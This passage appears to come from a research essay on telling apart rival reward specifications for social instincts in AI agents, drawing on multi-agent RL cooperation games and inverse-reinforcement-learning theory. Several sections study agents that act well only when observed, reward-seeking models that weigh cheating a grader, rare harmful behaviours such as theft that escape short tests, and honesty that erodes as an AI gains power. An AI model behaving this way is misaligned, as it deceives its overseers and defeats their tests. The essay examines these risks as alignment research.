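| Approval, imagined thanks that fade by 1% | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.34 | Stops after 62 |

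The agent that stops helping after 11 episodes doesn't start again when it returns to its old village. Its value for helping stays at 0.28 because it no longer helps and so gets no approval from the people there. A single act of help, perhaps by accident, would bring enough approval to raise the value above 0.3 again. An experimenter would therefore get different results depending on whether they tested the agent in the village or the unseen world first.

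This assumes that the agent has come to value helping for its own sake. If it had learned to value approval instead, it could stop helping as soon as it knew that nobody was watching, since stopping would require only a new belief. The same circuit can therefore produce an agent that stops helping immediately, later, or never.

A difference between circuits can also stay hidden because the agent avoids the experience that would reveal it. Byrnes has never smoked because he doesn't want to become addicted, and he calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration". Agents can also miss experiences by accident. In the gate world, the act-based agent could get more reward by trapping its partner again, but it won't have learned this if it has never tried closing the gate.

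### Generalization before and after the reward signal

Imagined approval could keep bringing reward even when real approval never comes because, in Byrnes's account, thoughts alone can trigger rewards. If an important person made a confusing remark an hour ago and you now realize it was a compliment, you get the reward now. Byrnes uses the example of a spider to explain how this could work.

Seeing a big spider is a bad sign, and so is having reason to believe one is nearby but out of sight. The genome can build a detector for the sight of a spider, using simple patterns of shape and movement, but it can't build one for the belief. The only link between the two situations is that they involve many of the same concepts.

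If generalization happens only after the reward signal, the agent at first avoids hidden spiders because they resemble visible ones. But believing in a hidden spider never brings a punishment, so the agent learns that hidden spiders are fine. After seeing a spider, it could feel better by closing its eyes. If generalization happens before the reward signal, a learned predictor recognizes the belief as spider-related and triggers a punishment, which gives the agent a lasting reason to avoid hidden spiders.

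The two designs look alike at first, so a test with one hidden spider would probably miss the difference. Suppose both agents start by valuing a hidden spider at −0.6. With the update rule above, this value rises to −0.54 after one uneventful episode and −0.29 after seven in the agent that generalizes only after the signal. The other agent gets a punishment of 0.6 each time, so its value stays at −0.6.

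The predictor could also unlearn its response, since it would often respond when no spider was in view. Byrnes suggests that the brain prevents this by switching the predictor's learning on and off. In the toy version in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, a predictor learns only while the person pays attention to what they see. When they imagine or remember something, it still responds but doesn't learn. Similarly, the detector for other people would learn when a face or voice was present, and would respond without learning when the person only thought about somebody.

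Byrnes illustrates the effect with an all-powerful being called Omega. On the first day, Omega offers him a button that would put a speck of dust in a distant alien's eye and save 100,000 people from HIV, and he presses it. The offers get worse each day, and by day 10 the button would destroy a planet of billions of peaceful aliens in exchange for a small bubble tea for his spouse. He refuses, although nobody would ever know. Byrnes expects that an AGI whose reward depended only on visible events would gradually learn to accept such offers. He thinks he would keep refusing because the thought of the aliens' suffering gives him a real negative reward, and he doesn't unlearn this reaction when no people are around.

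This is part of the explanation missing from his argument about behaviorist rewards, though he thinks there is more to it. It also means that a social-instinct specification has to state when each predictor learns. Two programmers could write the same reward formula for the compassion / spite circuit, but only one might let the detector for other people learn all the time. Both agents would care about absent friends at first. The agent whose detector always learns would often think of them with no face or voice present, so the detector would learn to ignore such thoughts and the agent's concern would fade.

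### Would by-product empathy last?

The empathy that Millidge describes in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* comes from generalization after the reward signal. In the chocolate example, the agent's reward model assigned weights of 0.5 each to "someone is eating chocolate" and "it is me". Each time the agent watches someone else eat and tastes nothing, the weight on "someone is eating chocolate" should fall. If it falls by a tenth of its value each time, and the agent eats no chocolate in between, it is about 0.06 after 20 occasions. When the agent next eats chocolate itself, it gets more reward than expected, and over several such meals "it is me" gains most of the credit.

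In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes compares this to the way people learn about food. A child who loves tofu may like the look of feta, but that stops mattering after the first bite. Liking tofu doesn't make adults like feta. They also know the difference between eating tofu and watching a friend eat it, since only eating it involves chewing, a taste and a full stomach. Byrnes accepts that a baby who likes hugs might briefly enjoy seeing someone else get one, but he says this effect "doesn't even last five minutes".

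Millidge argues that completely separate concepts for oneself and others would be wasteful, requiring at least twice the storage and twice the data. Byrnes accepts that the concepts overlap permanently, and thinks evolution may have used the overlap to build social instincts. But an agent can still value overlapping concepts differently. In the chocolate example, it can keep a single concept of eating chocolate and still learn that only its own chocolate brings reward.

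Millidge also cites evidence that empathy is widespread and persistent. Rats that see another rat get shocked become more sensitive to pain themselves, and rats will not pull a lever for food if doing so shocks another rat. In a brain-recording study of Jewish Israeli and Arab Palestinian adolescents, both groups showed an initial spike of empathy even toward the other side, then suppressed it. So empathy, at least in the adolescents, lasted far longer than five minutes. But an innate circuit for empathy would also produce these findings, so they don't show that empathy is a by-product of learning.

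A commenter suggested that in a very social species, empathy might need no extra circuit because other people's well-being often predicts one's own, as when a child depends on its parents. Byrnes replied that people would drop this habit once it stopped being useful. He gave the example of driving, which was illegal, dangerous and taboo for him throughout his childhood, but which he started doing without hesitation when he was old enough.

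Byrnes is right that a learner tends to correct the mistake when it gets accurate feedback, but the agent has to see its prediction fail. An agent that expects to feel pain when another is injured, and therefore always prevents the injury, never learns that it would have felt nothing. By-product empathy could therefore last longer for preventable harms than for pleasures the agent often watches. Millidge suggests that another brain region might turn the empathic signal into a real reward. This would also make empathy last, but the region would then be an additional mechanism of the kind Byrnes says is necessary.

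In a simulation, slow learning could make by-product empathy look permanent. If the agent's value for other people's chocolate fell by only 1% each time, it would still be 0.18 after 100 occasions.

### The same circuit in different adults

An experimenter can also make the opposite mistake and attribute differences between agents to different circuits when the agents share the same circuit. Byrnes, for example, explains why some people are driven more by compassion and others more by a wish for admiration by differences in attention and arousal. His explanation is speculative and starts from his impressions of people rather than measurements.

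A made-up example shows how large the effect could be. Two agents have the compassion / spite circuit, and each could have 20 moments of eye contact or greeting a day and 80 glimpses of people busy with something else. Suppose other people's feelings are equally strong each time. One agent reacts to eye contact with an arousal of 1 and to glimpses with only 0.05, so its daily totals are 20 and 4. More than 80% of its social reward comes when somebody is thinking about the agent, and it learns to want admiration. The other agent reacts to glimpses with 0.5, but finds eye contact so overwhelming that it avoids three-quarters of it. Its totals are 5 and 40, and it learns mainly to care how others are doing.

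This tilt could be self-reinforcing. An agent that wants admiration will probably seek out people who pay attention to it, so it will get even more of its reward when it has their attention. Small early differences in arousal might then lead to large differences between adults.

An experimenter who raises one agent with each candidate can't tell whether a difference comes from the circuits or from the arousal settings and upbringing. Suppose helping rates among agents with the same circuit have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across upbringings, and two candidates truly differ by 5 points. Detecting that difference with the usual 80% chance of success would take about 140 separate upbringings per candidate. Using the same upbringing for every agent would reduce the variation, but the result might hold only for that upbringing.

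### Learned goals outside the training world

In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues studied deep reinforcement learning agents that learned their tasks well but, in a new environment, competently pursued a goal their designers hadn't intended. This is called goal misgeneralization. Two years earlier, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues had described a related problem, underspecification, in which the same training procedure can produce models that perform equally well in testing but differently in use. Changing only the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, can be enough to cause the difference.

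Because of underspecification, agents with the same circuit and the same upbringing may still behave differently in a new world. If agents with rival circuits behave differently there, the experimenter has to train many agents with each circuit, using different random seeds, to find out whether the circuits are responsible.

Brown and Young (2026) ran a larger study of how agents generalize, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents in simple mazes to reach an object with a particular color and shape, such as a red cross. An agent got 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for every other step. Twelve agents learned to pursue one object, and 96 learned to pursue one object and then another, with 3 million training steps for each. They then put every agent in mazes containing two objects and recorded which it reached first. They tested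 276 pairs, 100 times each, including objects with a color and shapes that no agent had seen in training.

During training, "go to the red cross", "go to crosses" and "go to red things" earned the same reward. In the new mazes, the agents tended to follow shape more than color, and crosses had the strongest influence. Their choices were fairly consistent. When Brown and Young scored each object using some of an agent's choices, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs. The reward function didn't determine these preferences, which came partly from the type of network, since it tends to rely more on shape than color.

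The agents that learned two goals kept some of their attachment to the first. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, and training raises these values until the goal object is valuable enough. In a simplified version, all features are equally noticeable and a goal object has to reach a value of 4. Training on a red cross gives 2 to red and 2 to cross. A red diamond then starts with a value of 2, so training on it adds 1 to red and 1 to diamond. The final values are 3 for red, 2 for cross and 1 for diamond. If the red diamond comes first, diamond ends up with 2 and cross with 1.

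The model reproduces several of the findings. Features shared by both goals gain value in both stages, features of the first goal keep their value, and features of the second gain less than they would have if the second goal had been learned alone. Similarly, an agent that first learned to value approval might later learn to value relief only weakly, because approval already explained most of its reward. But the order of the goals seems to have had a fairly small effect overall, since a version of the model that ignored order predicted the agents' choices almost as well.

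The persistence of old goals fits Byrnes's claim that unrewarded desires fade, because the second-stage mazes in this part of the study contained only the new goal. An agent that had learned to pursue black diamonds and was now learning to pursue red crosses never encountered a black diamond, so its old desire had no chance to predict reward wrongly. However, the study used only one kind of network, one learning algorithm and one seed per agent.

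### Which traits spread during training

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* proposes that training a language model favors a motivation to the extent that the motivation leads to behavior that gets it selected. Prior tendencies, such as the maze agents' attention to shape, also affect which motivations develop. When two motivations lead to the same behavior throughout training, selection can't favor either, so these tendencies determine which one develops.

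Training can also spread a trait that brings no reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, a result from population genetics that relates the change in a trait to the trait's correlation with success. In one experiment, a small simulated agent received reward for the quality of its actions, and the researchers varied only how an unrewarded trait was distributed among those actions. The trait became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and rarer when the correlation was negative.

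An approval-driven agent could relieve suffering more and more often simply because relief and approval go together in its world. The experiment also shows that a trait can't spread or disappear if no available action displays it. For instance, if no agent in a simulated village can rewrite another's desires, training can't select against doing so.

Rare behavior also changes slowly at first. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), each batch of training increases the weight of a behavior in proportion to how common it is and how far above average it scores. If two behaviors have the same advantage, one that appears in one attempt out of 1,000 at first gains weight a hundredth as fast as one that appears in one out of ten. A profitable kind of theft could therefore stay rare throughout a short test and spread later. A related equation for reward, with one constant fitted on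 a single run, predicted gains in each part of the reward across 318 runs, and these predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops a more general method called Trait Selection Decomposition. It measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so researchers can test their explanations quantitatively. Van der Weij and colleagues verified the method on several training setups and models.

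One such pressure may come from variety in training. *Physics of RL* proposes that more variety makes a model more likely to develop reward-seeking, in which it works out what earns reward and does that. Suppose training consists of 1,000 episodes. A habit useful in only one environment gets about 100 episodes of practice if there are ten environments, but only one if there are 1,000. A strategy that works everywhere, as reward-seeking might, gets 1,000 in either case. In the paper's toy model, enough variety lets reward-seeking win even if it is very unlikely at the start.

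This complicates Cannell's plan to test agents in many different worlds. Variety helps expose narrow rules, such as helping only people who wear red. But if the agents also learn in those worlds, variety may favor agents that seek reward itself, which can look good in every world. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a model that could cheat on a programming task, reasons that the grader would probably notice, and solves the task honestly. It behaves the same as a model that never thought about reward.

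*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes a way to separate the two. They took four versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and that someone else, such as its users, wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader. But in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), vigji tried the method on versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. Reinforcement learning may therefore produce reward-seeking in some models but not others, and the reason isn't yet clear.

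Differences between social drives could also take a long time to appear because an agent's desires compete. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* raises the possibility that desires about how the future turns out could eventually displace desires to be honest or helpful. It also suggests that honesty and helpfulness in people may depend on a balance of power that wouldn't exist between people and a far more capable AI. In either case, an agent could behave well for years out of genuine desires that its circuit produced, and change only after further learning or a large gain in power.

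## Simulated agents that cooperate under different social rewards

Several research groups have given learning agents different built-in social rewards and set them the same task. They wanted to find rewards that lead to cooperation, so they mostly recorded how well each group of agents did, not whether an observer could tell two rewards apart. Nobody appears to have put two rival circuits for human social instincts, such as the compassion / spite circuit and by-product empathy, into the same learner and tested whether they produce distinguishable behavior. The closest evidence, mostly from 2018 to 2021, comes from much simpler rewards.

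### A dirty river and a shared orchard

Much of this work uses two games, Cleanup and Harvest, which Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) describe in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. In both, five agents move around a grid for 1,000 time steps. They see only the squares around them and get 1 point for each apple they collect.

In Cleanup, apples grow in a field only if a distant river is clean enough. Waste keeps appearing in the river, and once it covers 40% of the water, no apples grow at all. Each game starts in that state, so an agent has to clean the river before any of them can eat. An agent earns nothing while it cleans, and the new apples go to whichever agents are in the field.

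In Harvest, the agents have to leave some apples unpicked. A picked apple has a 5% chance of growing back at each step if at least three other apples remain within two squares, 2% if two remain, and 0.5% if one remains. It never grows back if none remain, so a group that strips an area gets no more apples there for the rest of the game.

In both games, agents can also punish each other by firing a beam, which takes 1 point from the agent that fires it and 50 from the agent it hits. Agents with no social reward usually learn to stop punishing each other, but they clean too little in Cleanup and pick too fast in Harvest.

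### Guilt, envy and a preferred split

One way to make agents cooperate is to have their reward depend on how their earnings compare with everyone else's. Hughes and colleagues adapted a model of fairness from economics. With N agents, the reward of agent i on each step is

rᵢ − a/(N − 1) × Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − b/(N − 1) × Σ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

where rᵢ is the agent's points from the game on that step, eᵢ is a running total of its recent points, and the sums run over the other agents j. The number a sets the strength of envy, the penalty for being behind, and b sets the strength of guilt, the penalty for being ahead. The best results came with a = 5 and b = 0.05. Suppose one agent has a recent total of 10 and the other four have 6 each. At these strengths, guilt costs the leader 0.2 points on that step, and envy costs each of the others 5.

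In Cleanup, guilt worked well but envy didn't help. In groups of five guilty agents, two cleaned regularly and the group collected many apples. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, but one envious agent among five was enough to make the harvest sustainable. It fined the agents that took too much, although the fines greatly reduced the group's reward. An experimenter who saw only one game might conclude that the emotion that worked there is what makes agents cooperate.

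When Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt or envy signal, the benefit disappeared. The social reward seems to work largely as early feedback, because overpicking otherwise does no visible harm until much later. A reward can therefore raise cooperation by making a task easier to learn, rather than by giving the agent a preference for better outcomes for others.

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, instead gave each agent a preferred split between itself and others, which psychologists call its social value orientation. The actual split is an angle,

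θ = arctan(average points of the others / own points)

and the agent's reward is

rᵢ − w × |θ* − θ|

where θ* is the preferred angle and w sets how much it matters. An angle of 0° means that the agent gets everything, 45° means equal shares, and 90° means that the others get everything. The angle is the same whether everyone earns 1 point or 100, so the social part of this reward depends only on how the agents divide the apples. Any wish for more apples has to come from rᵢ.

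### Influence over others

The reward that Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) propose in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* doesn't refer to other agents' points at all. It is a weighted sum of the agent's own points and its influence on what others do. The influence of agent k on agent j is

Σ p(aⱼ | aₖ) × log [p(aⱼ | aₖ) / p(aⱼ)]

where the sum runs over j's possible actions. Here p(aⱼ | aₖ) is the probability of j's action given what k actually did, and p(aⱼ) is its probability averaged over everything k might have done. Suppose k is equally likely to move or stand still, and j goes to the field 90% of the time if k moves and 10% of the time if it doesn't. On average j goes half the time, so k's influence is about 0.53 bits whichever it does. Over many steps this reward averages out to the mutual information between the agents' actions,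 so it is a social form of the empowerment that Cannell uses to explain status-seeking.

The influence reward led to more cooperation in these games, although nothing in its formula favors helping, and Jaques and colleagues note that an agent could influence others in uncooperative ways. In one Cleanup run, an agent with this reward moved only to pursue apples. Its movements showed the other agents whether apples had appeared outside their view, and they changed their plans accordingly.

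In another of their experiments, which resembles the gate world, one agent is trapped in a box, and a second can either open the box or eat apples, which never run out. A selfish agent never opened the box. An agent with the influence reward opened it in 88% of runs, usually within the first few steps, because a free partner's behavior can change much more than a trapped one's. A sympathetic agent would presumably open the box too, so an observer who saw only the rescue would have no reason to suspect that the agent was rewarded for influence.

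### Rewards that evolved

Researchers can also let a simulated form of evolution choose the reward. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) added the output of a very small neural network to each agent's points:

v₁ × max(0, w₁·f + b₁) + v₂ × max(0, w₂·f + b₂)

The list f contains the recent earnings of all five agents, w₁ and w₂ are lists of weights, and the other symbols are single numbers. Evolution adjusted everything except f. In the most successful version, all five agents in a game had the same reward network. A network spread if the group earned a lot, while an agent's policy spread if that agent earned a lot.

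These shared networks did about as well as the hand-written inequity aversion. When each agent had its own network and met partners at random, evolution produced mostly selfish rewards. In Cleanup, agents with these rewards did no better than agents with no social reward, and in Harvest they did only moderately better.

The innate rewards that evolved also differed between the games, though a researcher might call the agents in both prosocial. In Cleanup, either v₁ or v₂ ended up close to zero, and Wang and colleagues suggest that it was enough for agents to find other agents' earnings rewarding. In Harvest, both numbers became large, with opposite signs.

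### Comparing the scores

The table gives the collective return, the total points that a group earned. Selfish agents have a preferred angle of 0° in McKee and colleagues' study and no social reward in the other two studies.

| Study | Reward | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaques and colleagues | Selfish | 89 | 485 |
| | Inequity aversion (figures from Hughes and colleagues) | 275 | 750 |
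| | Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| | Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| | Influence, estimated with a learned model of the others | 392 | 588 |
| Wang and colleagues | Selfish | about 0 | about 400 |
| | Evolved, shared by all players | similar to inequity aversion | similar to inequity aversion |
| McKee and colleagues | Selfish (all 0°) | −10 | 588* |
| | Equal shares (all 45°) | 1 | 666* |
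| | Altruistic (all 90°) | 564 | 1,553* |
| | Mixed, averaging 75° | 1,939 | 1,168* |

*In HarvestPatch, a variant in which the apples grow in separate patches.

Scores from different studies are not comparable. In Cleanup, agents rewarded only with points from the game scored 89 in Jaques and colleagues' study but about 0 in Wang and colleagues'. Jaques and colleagues trained the same five agents together throughout, while the other two groups drew five players at a time from populations of 50 and 30. The studies also used different learning algorithms.

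Even the first five rows are not directly comparable. The inequity aversion figures come from the earlier paper. In the version with influence through actions, only one of the five agents had the influence reward in Cleanup, and three had it in Harvest. Each influence score also comes from the best settings found in a search, with five random seeds, which is few given how much results can vary between seeds.

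In two of the studies, the ranking of the rewards depends on the game. Influence through actions did better than inequity aversion in Harvest and worse in Cleanup, and the version of influence with a learned model did the reverse. McKee and colleagues' pure altruists beat the mixed population in HarvestPatch but earned less than a third as much in Cleanup. So a tie between two rewards in one game would be little evidence of how they compare in the other.

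### Groups with good scores and unequal members

Besides each group's total points, McKee and colleagues measured how equally the points were divided among its agents, on a scale from 0, where one agent gets everything, to 1, where all get the same. Their altruistic populations scored 0.29 in HarvestPatch and 0.41 in Cleanup, compared with 0.76 and 0.87 for the mixed populations.

The altruists were so unequal because each preferred that the others get the apples, but some of them had to eat the apples. Most agents settled into working for the group, while a few specialized in eating. An observer would probably call one of the eaters selfish, although it had the same reward function as the agents that fed it.

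Jaques and colleagues found something similar when they rewarded agents for their own points plus 0.85 times everyone else's. Total points went up, but in Cleanup the researchers found no solution with a total above 20 in which every agent earned more than zero.

In Harvest, a group can earn more when one agent fails to learn and never picks apples, because the other four can then more easily avoid using up the supply. Jaques and colleagues excluded runs in which this happened, as Hughes and colleagues had done. This makes sense when testing whether agents cooperate, but it would discard useful evidence when comparing rival specifications, since one reward might cause such failures more often than another.

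In a mixed population from each game, McKee and colleagues found that agents with higher preferred angles cleaned more of the river, were more likely to leave the last apple in a patch, and kept farther from other agents. Two populations could earn the same total score and still differ on all three of these individual measures. Most published comparisons rely on group scores, so they don't establish whether individual agents with different rewards behaved alike.

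### Seeing a partner's need and sharing it

The agents in Yoshida and Man's *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) are somewhat closer to a proposed brain circuit. Each has an energy level that it has to keep near a set point. Its drive D measures how far it is from that point, and its reward on each step is

k × (Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁)

where k is a positive constant, so the agent gets a reward when its need falls.

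In the simplest world, modeled on experiments with capuchin monkeys, only one of two agents has access to food. On each step it either eats or passes food to its partner. A well-fed agent has a 10% chance of becoming hungry on each step, and the run ends if either agent stays hungry for ten steps in a row. Yoshida and Man compared four designs for the agent with the food:

- It responds only to its own need.
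- It also sees whether its partner is hungry.
- It can't see this, but its drive is its own need plus half its partner's.
- It sees its partner's need and shares it.

Agents with either of the first two designs rarely passed food, and their runs ended early. Seeing the partner's hunger made no difference to an agent that wasn't rewarded for relieving it. The other two designs both kept the pair alive for a long time, so an experimenter who recorded only survival could have mistaken them for the same design. But the agent that couldn't see its partner's need passed food often, whether or not the partner was hungry, while the agent that could see it passed food more selectively. These two agents had the same reward formula and differed only in what they could perceive, so a complete specification has to cover perception too.

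In a later experiment, the agent had to infer its partner's energy level from the partner's outward expression. All agents used the same fixed network to turn energy into expressions. The agent learned to read its own expressions, since it knew its own energy level, and then read its partner's in the same way. The predictor in Byrnes's compassion / spite circuit similarly learns from a person's own feelings and then responds to someone else's. However, Yoshida and Man's design has no friend-or-enemy sign and doesn't adjust for how important the partner is.

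When the agent had learned to read its partner's need, pairs survived for about 350 steps if it only perceived the need, an average of 2,147 if it shared the need, and 2,625 or 2,812 if it did both, depending on how it perceived the need. The 95% confidence intervals for sharing alone and for doing both overlap, so survival time didn't clearly separate them. Agents that shared a need they had never learned to read still kept the pair alive for over 1,100 steps, which Yoshida and Man didn't expect. This didn't happen in the simplest world, where energy was either high or low, so they suggest it may come from representing energy as a continuous quantity, but they call for more experiments. An agent with a badly wrong picture of its partner's feelings can therefore still look fairly kind.

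These simulations also can't show whether shared need has to work through relief. A relief reward of k × (Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁) leads to the same best policy as a penalty on need of k × (1 − γ) × D at every later step, apart from how each counts the end of a run, because terms cancel as they do in potential shaping. With the γ of 0.99 used here, the penalty is 1% of k per unit of need. Agents with either reward would feed the partner at the same times.

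The Aintelope project, which three people in Hamburg started in 2022, set out to simulate Byrnes's framework more directly. In its first few months the team built a toy world and a simple learning agent, and collected more than 60 candidate instincts from neuroscience and other fields. They hoped to show that a few instincts could produce prosocial behavior, but at that stage they had not simulated groups of agents and had no results on rival instincts. If a designer can include or omit each of 60 instincts, there are about 10¹⁸ combinations, and any practical test would presumably fail to distinguish a huge number of them.

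### Unfamiliar partners

In most of these experiments, agents met only partners that had trained alongside them. Melting Pot, a test suite from DeepMind, puts trained agents into familiar worlds with unfamiliar partners and doesn't let them learn further. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, with 21 worlds and more than 80 test scenarios. They trained agents with three learning algorithms, rewarding some with their own points and others, called prosocial, with the group's average.

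One of the games was based on the Stag Hunt, in which cooperation pays best but is risky if the partner doesn't cooperate, and another was based on Bach or Stravinsky, in which partners want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. In these two games, prosocial and selfish agents trained with two of the algorithms got similar scores in training, but the prosocial agents scored closer to agents that acted at random when they played with unfamiliar partners. They had met only cooperators in training, so they never learned to deal with partners that took advantage of them.

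This is probably the closest existing result to the problem of rival specifications, but it showed only that the agents had similar scores in training, not that their behavior was indistinguishable. A lower score also doesn't mean that the prosocial agents had become less kind, because Melting Pot counts only the points of the agents under test. Their unfamiliar partners generally earned more with prosocial agents than with selfish ones. In Melting Pot's version of Cleanup, only prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random. Leibo and colleagues suggest that doing well across the suite requires agents to switch between selfish and prosocial behavior as the situation demands.

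*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) expanded the suite to over 50 worlds and 250 scenarios, and 23 teams later entered a contest based on it. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the results from 51 scenarios that the teams had not seen. They estimated each entry's cooperative abilities with a statistical model, based on its scores and what each scenario required. Some lower-scoring entries turned out to be better at cooperating than higher-scoring ones, and the top entries tended to do well where cooperation wasn't needed. The contest's organizers reported that the winner had used hand-written rules for particular worlds. Even a test with unfamiliar partners can therefore give a high score to an agent with no general social motive.

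It is less clear how an agent's social preferences affect its behavior toward strangers. According to *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023), researchers had hardly explored how a mixture of preferences in a population helps its members generalize to new partners.

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer contest between agents built on language models. The agents faced problems such as haggling, organizing workers and agreeing on a pub, with unfamiliar partners and in situations their designers hadn't seen. Some did moderately well at negotiation, but they struggled when they had to persuade others or enforce norms. Today's models may do better than those in the contest, which took place in 2024. Entrants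 supplied only the code around a language model, such as its memory and the way it processed what it observed, so the contest didn't compare innate rewards.

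## Why a match with human behavior does not certify a specification

An experimenter who compares two simulated candidates knows exactly what rewards each one gives, so a computer can search for a world where they behave differently. Sympathy and approval rewards, for example, lead to different behavior in a world where nobody notices help. But to learn which candidate is more like people, the experimenter also has to know what people do in that world, and more computing doesn't provide that.

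In experiments on why people help, psychologists have staged a few situations where the candidate specifications would produce different behavior, but most such situations cannot be staged. No one can raise a child among people who never show gratitude, or give someone permanent power over a society and replay the choice a hundred times. Most human data come from ordinary life, where relief and approval usually occur together and the candidates tend to produce the same behavior.

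The list of candidates may also be incomplete. If a colleague secretly runs one of three known candidates and hands over the records, the experimenter can identify it by ruling out the other two. When the records come from people, the remaining candidate may only be the least wrong of the three.

### Motives and the way people act on them

In a simulation, the experimenter also knows how the agents turn rewards into actions, because someone wrote the learning algorithm. For people, both the rewards and the learning are uncertain, and a mistake about one can hide a mistake about the other.

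Suppose people help 70% of the time when their partner can see them and 55% of the time when nobody notices. An agent with half the sympathy reward and half the approval reward gains a net 0.6 from helping in the first case and 0.15 in the second, as calculated earlier. If it is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1.41, it helps at the same rates as people. The purely sympathetic agent gains 0.6 and helps 70% of the time in both cases, so it seems to fail.

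But perhaps people are purely sympathetic and believe that help works only 45% of the time, instead of 90%, when nobody sees it. Unseen help is then worth 0.45 − 0.3 = 0.15 to them, and they also help 55% of the time. An experimenter who didn't ask about their beliefs would conclude that they want approval.

*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, describes how a model that leaves out something affecting people's choices can infer a reward that includes the effects of their beliefs and constraints. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) describes a related case, in which a biased person in one environment behaves the same as an unbiased person in a rescaled one.

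### Rewards that fit any behavior

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, took this ambiguity to its limit. They call whatever turns a reward function into a policy a planner. It includes all of a person's rationality, biases and mistakes. If the planner is p and the reward function is R, the person's policy is

π = p(R)

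and an observer sees only π. Even an observer who knows π perfectly can choose any R at all, because some planner turns it into π.

Three of the pairs that fit are degenerate. Suppose a woman in the gate world always pushes while her partner is stuck and waits once he is free.

- She plans perfectly, and her reward is 1 for whatever she in fact does in each situation and 0 for anything else.
- She always picks the action with the lowest reward, and her reward is −1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else. She hates every act she performs.
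- Her planner ignores rewards and produces the same policy whatever they are. Her reward is zero everywhere.

Observing her with more gates doesn't help, because each pair can be extended to cover whatever she does there. The earlier result that two gates are enough assumed that the observer knew how the agent chooses.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the degenerate pairs, because they are always among the simplest pairs that fit. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that describes something. In any pair that fits, running the planner on the reward function produces the policy, so a description of the pair also describes the policy. A few more lines of code turn that policy into a degenerate pair. If the simplest pair that fits takes a million bits and the extra lines take 500, no degenerate pair needs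 more than 1,000,500 bits.

The same method produces an opposite for every sensible explanation. If a planner p and a compassionate reward function R together explain how someone behaves, then so do the spiteful reward function −R and a planner that flips the sign of any reward it is given before planning as p does. The program for the second pair is barely longer.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation people would consider reasonable is much more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to say how biased each decision is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair has to account for such details, and people from different cultures disagree on what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that this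 part of their argument is only a conjecture.

It is also the weakest part. The reasonable pair can be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate the behavior. If human behavior really comes from innate rewards and a learning algorithm, the shortest program may well contain both. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, which can matter because a common rule halves a program's prior probability for each extra bit. Under that rule, 20 extra bits would make a degenerate pair about a million times less likely. However, program lengths depend on the programming language, and a different language could easily reverse a 20-bit lead.

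Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Nobody can learn these from behavior alone. People must already share some of them, because they often agree about what somebody else wants. In an online discussion, Byrnes guessed that even a perfect model of the human brain wouldn't help without a way to read beliefs, preferences and biases from it.

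Byrnes's own theory provides part of such a method. In it, the Steering Subsystem issues rewards and the Learning Subsystem learns from them. If that is right, the three degenerate pairs are false descriptions of the brain. But the evidence against them comes from neuroscience, and a closer match with human behavior would not strengthen it.

### Small errors in the assumed planner

Researchers usually assume that people are roughly rational, which rules out the idea that people always choose what they hate. But *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that a small error in this assumption can cause a large error in the inferred reward.

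One measure of the distance between two reward functions runs from 0, where both rank all policies the same way, to 1, where they rank them in opposite ways. Two unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. If the observer assumes a slightly wrong discount factor, the inferred reward can be at least 0.5 from the true one, as long as actions have some effect on what happens next. The same is true if the observer is slightly wrong about the transition dynamics.

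Skalse and Abate explain the result for discount factors with a world that has a direct route and a detour. Suppose a man can go straight home, which brings no reward, or visit a sick friend first. The visit brings a reward of −89.5, then 100 one step later. His discount factor is 0.89, so the visit is worth −89.5 + 0.89 × 100 = −0.5 to him and he goes home. An observer who assumes his discount factor is 0.9 infers rewards that make the visit's value negative at 0.9, but his true rewards make it −89.5 + 0.9 × 100 = +0.5. An AI that plans with a discount factor of 0.9 would therefore visit the friend under his true rewards and go home under the inferred ones.

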